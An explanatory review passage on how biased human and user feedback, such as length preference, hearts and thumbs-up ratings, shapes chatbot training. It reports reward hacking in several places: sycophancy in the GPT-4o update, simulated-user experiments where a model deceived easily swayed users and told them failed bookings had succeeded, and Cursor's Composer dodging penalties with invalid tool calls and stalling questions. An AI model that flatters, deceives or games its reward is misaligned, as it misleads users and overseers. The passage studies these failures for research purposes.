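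For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest score to answers of a chosen length. The resulting model did about as well against the starting model as the one trained on the learned reward. However, the judges were language models, which may have favored longer answers. Length also cannot be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

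The bias in the labels was much smaller than its effect on the reward model. Annotators for WebGPT chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard for the model to learn from, and it gave the two answers similar scores. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in many pairs where the annotator had chosen the shorter one.

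The researchers tried to remove the bias by balancing the data so that longer answers won as often as shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the new language model's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, scores still correlated with length (0.62). Penalizing length during PPO also gave mixed results, and sometimes stopped the model from learning.

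### Confident answers with mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked at assertive wording, which is harder to measure than length and may hide factual errors. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in language models' answers and another to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

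The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers judged the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

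More careful workers would not necessarily solve this. In the study's attention checks, one of the two answers belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts separately from the request. Their poor overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgment of its details.

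Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but this does not prove that confident wording caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of bias, although the researchers knew what they were testing. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways. They suggest training a smaller group of annotators, which could help if the training teaches them to check facts.

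### Wrong models of the human

Every correction so far depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often, and that the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in value. The Bradley-Terry formula is this model applied to two options.

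*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the harm from people's irrational behaviour with the harm from misunderstanding it. In simulations, when the learner knew which kind of irrationality it faced, the differences between kinds did far less damage than wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the larger reward is worth little to them.

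Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model of the human has to be when a learner infers a person's goals from demonstrations, that is, from how the person acts. They proved two contrasting results.

First, an arbitrarily small error in a learner's model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the goals it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is a possible human whose behaviour almost exactly matches the model but whose goals are very different from the inferred ones. The proof constructs this human by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

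The second result rules out these cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more valuable to someone must not make them switch away from it, and their choices must respond clearly enough to changes in value. Then

average squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly choices respond. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The researchers also found simple navigation problems that break the assumption, but in their experiments, including one with real people playing a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the goals.

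A bound of this kind can hold even when the learner ranks two answers in the wrong order. We can apply it to the two answers of different length by treating the choice of an answer as the action. The learner expects annotators to choose the short answer 62% of the time, but they choose it 43% of the time, a KL divergence of only 0.08. Over the relevant range c is about 0.19, so the squared error can be at most about 0.85. The actual squared error is 0.8² = 0.64, which is within the bound, yet the learner still ranks the long answer higher.

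### Where comparisons differ from clicks

Annotators may favour whichever answer they read first, as searchers favour the top result, but developers can show the answers in random order without harming users. Suppose that coming first adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds. An answer that 70% of people truly prefer would then win 78% of the time when it comes first and 61% when it comes second. With random order it would win 69% of the time overall, so the bias would only add a little noise. If developers always put a new model's answers first, the data would stay biased in that model's favour.

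Comparisons are much scarcer than clicks. A popular query can collect thousands of clicks on the same few results, whereas each pair in Gao and colleagues' experiment got one label. With one label per pair, errors can average out only across different pairs, through features that many answers share. Length is one such feature, so a preference for longer answers can affect the scores of answers to requests that no annotator saw.

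Search engines and language model training also use scores differently. A search engine chooses among existing pages, although website owners may rewrite theirs to attract clicks. A language model can write new answers, and PPO trains it towards whatever scores highest, as the longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiment show.

This pressure can make even random errors matter. Suppose that 100 answers are equally good, and that the reward model's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 too high. PPO steers the language model towards such errors, which persist as long as the reward model stays the same. New comparisons of the language model's latest answers can correct them, but can't correct a bias towards long answers if the people making the comparisons share it. Lee and colleagues' robots learned from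 new comparisons in this way, with the teacher judging new behaviour as training went on.

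## User reactions as a training signal for chatbots

Paid annotators judge answers to requests that other people made. A chatbot's users also react to its answers by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, adding a heart, rephrasing the question or saying thanks. These reactions are the closest counterpart to clicks in language model training. Like clicks, they cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who needed the answer.

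Unlike searchers, chatbot users can read an answer before they react to it. But most never react, and they usually see only one answer, which they often can't check. A chatbot may also get approval that has little to do with how useful its answer was, by flattering the user, glossing over a mistake or wishing the user a lovely day.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to an answer, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first-day answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If 30% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% did.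 The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may both give more hearts and return more often.

Because hearts are so rare, they may reflect the tastes of a small group. Suppose that 5% of a million answers go to people who use hearts, and that these people give hearts to 2% of plain answers and 3% of effusive ones. An effusive chatbot would get 1,500 hearts instead of 1,000, even if everyone else found it irritating.

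Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million conversations, a tenth of which contained a heart. The model scored answers with a heart above answers without one about 85% of the time, but it seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 language model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. In a live test, they assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million messages for each version.

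| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the reward for hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts per answer | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million answers. The margin of error for the moderate version runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and should probably be wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one user may have sent many. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. If they follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the drop of 0.25 means a typical baseline answer would beat a typical answer from the aggressive version about 56% of the time. The live test counted hearts, which training also rewarded,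 so it can't show whether the new versions served people better.

In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, but a goodbye in the middle of a conversation doesn't help the user. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

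A single reaction is also harder to interpret than a comparison, since a heart may mean that the answer was good or that the user is easily pleased. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters by splitting a public set of comparisons, so that the reward model was trained on only one answer to each request, labelled good or bad. Its accuracy fell by only 3%. However, annotators had chosen the labels by comparing two answers, so the test left out differences in how readily people give approval.

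### Why the error can grow with training

A mistaken click leaves the page as it was, but training a chatbot on approval changes the answers that people will react to next.

Suppose that one answer in ten flatters the user, and that a reward model trained on reactions always scores flattering answers highest. In each round of training, the language model writes four answers to every request, and the developer trains it to imitate the one with the highest score. At least one of the four is flattering for 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of requests. If the model then flatters at that rate, the same calculation gives the following shares:

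| | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
| After one round | 34% |
| After two rounds | 81% |
| After three rounds | 99.9% |

If people's errors were unrelated to flattery, the share would stay at about 10%. The developer would sometimes pick a worse answer by chance, but these mistakes would not push the model in any particular direction.

Real training is usually slower than this. Han and colleagues also chose the best of four answers, but they penalised large changes to the model and rewarded helpfulness and safety as well. New reactions can also correct the drift, but only if users get tired of flattery and stop rewarding it.

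### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

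The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice published after the withdrawal, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

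In the short notice, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the longer account, published on 2 May, it said that the update combined several changes, including ones to how the model used memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

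An invented example shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the reward from ratings scores it 1.5 points lower. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. If they make up 50%, it trails by 0.25 points, so training favours the flattering answer.

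OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account includes an experiment that confirms it. A direct test would be to train the same update with and without the ratings and compare how often each version flattered people or wrongly agreed with them. Without such a test, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

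Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

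The A/B test could not independently check the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery, a test based on their ratings will show more flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results were good.
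- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model by hand.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.
- It would revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

### When only a few users are easily swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied what a model might do to get approval. They had other language models simulate users in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics, and set up some of these users to approve of answers that were bad for them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on the simulated ratings over several rounds.

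When all the simulated users gave such flawed approval, the model became harmful within a few rounds. It encouraged bad decisions, agreed with extreme opinions, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users easily swayed. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while still responding appropriately to the others. This happened even when the descriptions did not state that the users were gullible.

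An average over many users would not prevent this, because the model can give different answers to different people. Suppose that 98% of users approve of 80% of honest answers and 30% of flattering ones, while the other 2% approve of 20% and 90%:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
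| Flatters everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, honesty would get much more approval than flattery, because most users prefer it. Once the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it gets the most approval by flattering only the 2%. A company that looked only at overall approval would see a small improvement.

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this remedy, those tests often failed to detect the harm, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were easily swayed.

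The second remedy used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

These experiments show what training can do if some users approve of harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent users in general and that one of the settings was unrealistic. They add that testing this on real people would be costly and could be unethical. They expect the problem to be greater with users than with paid annotators, because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer,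 so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Feedback in the next message

Users also show what they think of an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for praise, corrections, complaints, rephrased requests and requests for clarification in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M. In a sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most feedback was negative. Satisfied users may leave without replying, so complaints are probably more common in replies than among users' opinions overall.

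In LMSYS-chat-1M, where people come to test models, many of the users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and their praise encouraged it to continue. Training on praise would therefore reward the model for complying.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. One method used the reactions directly, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the other methods, the small models learned to imitate new answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which was sometimes shown the user's complaint. The table gives the results with WildChat data on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, harder ones. Higher scores are better.

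| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

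Training on new answers that used the content of complaints gave the best results on short questions but much worse results than the other new answers on difficult ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than before training. With data from LMSYS-chat-1M, the gain on short questions appeared for Vicuna but not for Mistral. Much of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since new answers to random requests also helped Mistral.

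One possible reason is that complaints often reveal wishes that the first request did not mention. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, this method trains the model to answer the first request with a vegan recipe. WildBench's requests already state what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

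The software that identified feedback also added noise. When the researchers checked its output against conversations they had labelled in full, it had found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. These errors could average out if they were random, but not if the software missed some kinds of complaint more than others.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than these results suggest. They first removed complaints that reflected personal wishes, such as the one about the vegan recipe, leaving only the 48% that a language model judged should apply to everyone who made the same request. They then had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model addressed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint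 and 70% when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

However, when another language model compared the revisions, it often missed the improvement. Among cases where only the revision that used the complaint had dealt with the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour changes of style over corrections. A developer who used such a judge to decide which feedback to trust could discard some of the most useful complaints.

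A language model also judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.81 on answers into which the researchers had inserted a known error, so the evidence from those answers is stronger. The larger model fixed 95.6% of them when given a full explanation of the error and 86.3% without any feedback. The smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. In a smaller sample, telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, though less. This resembles a thumbs-down, from which the developer learns that an answer failed but not why.

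Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether a model can use feedback to revise an answer, not what happens when developers train on it. Liu and colleagues' benchmarks also used a language model as the judge, so the same bias might have hidden some benefits of training. But the pasta example would remain a problem even with a perfect judge, because training on a revision that suits one user can make the model's answers worse for others.

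Another approach is to ignore reactions that are hard to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to convert users' reactions into scores, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. The model gives no score if the user thanks the assistant for its effort, is sarcastic, hedges or says nothing. This should reduce the number of misread reactions, but a flattering answer would still get a high score if the user sincerely praised it.

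### How companies now use reactions

Meta has since used reactions more cautiously in chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. They used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward because reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried five kinds of reaction but kept only two: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. They used predictions of these two to help choose examples for the model to imitate, and described the use of reactions in reinforcement learning as an open research question. The live tests therefore support the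 process as a whole, but don't show how much the reactions contributed. The tests also measured engagement, which on Twitter was only a weak guide to what people wanted.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, relies on reactions much more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass automated tests. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The company gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a thumbs-up because the user has had a chance to run it, although users can still miss mistakes.

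Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that success earns 1 point and failure loses 1 point. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better if it makes an invalid request and the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

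Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like these are easier to discover with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for a missing edit, but less so for flattery or a mistake that nobody notices.

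Cursor had earlier used this approach for Tab, which suggests code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. A developer could not have learned this from the acceptance rate alone, because that rate could also rise if the model stopped making useful but uncertain suggestions.
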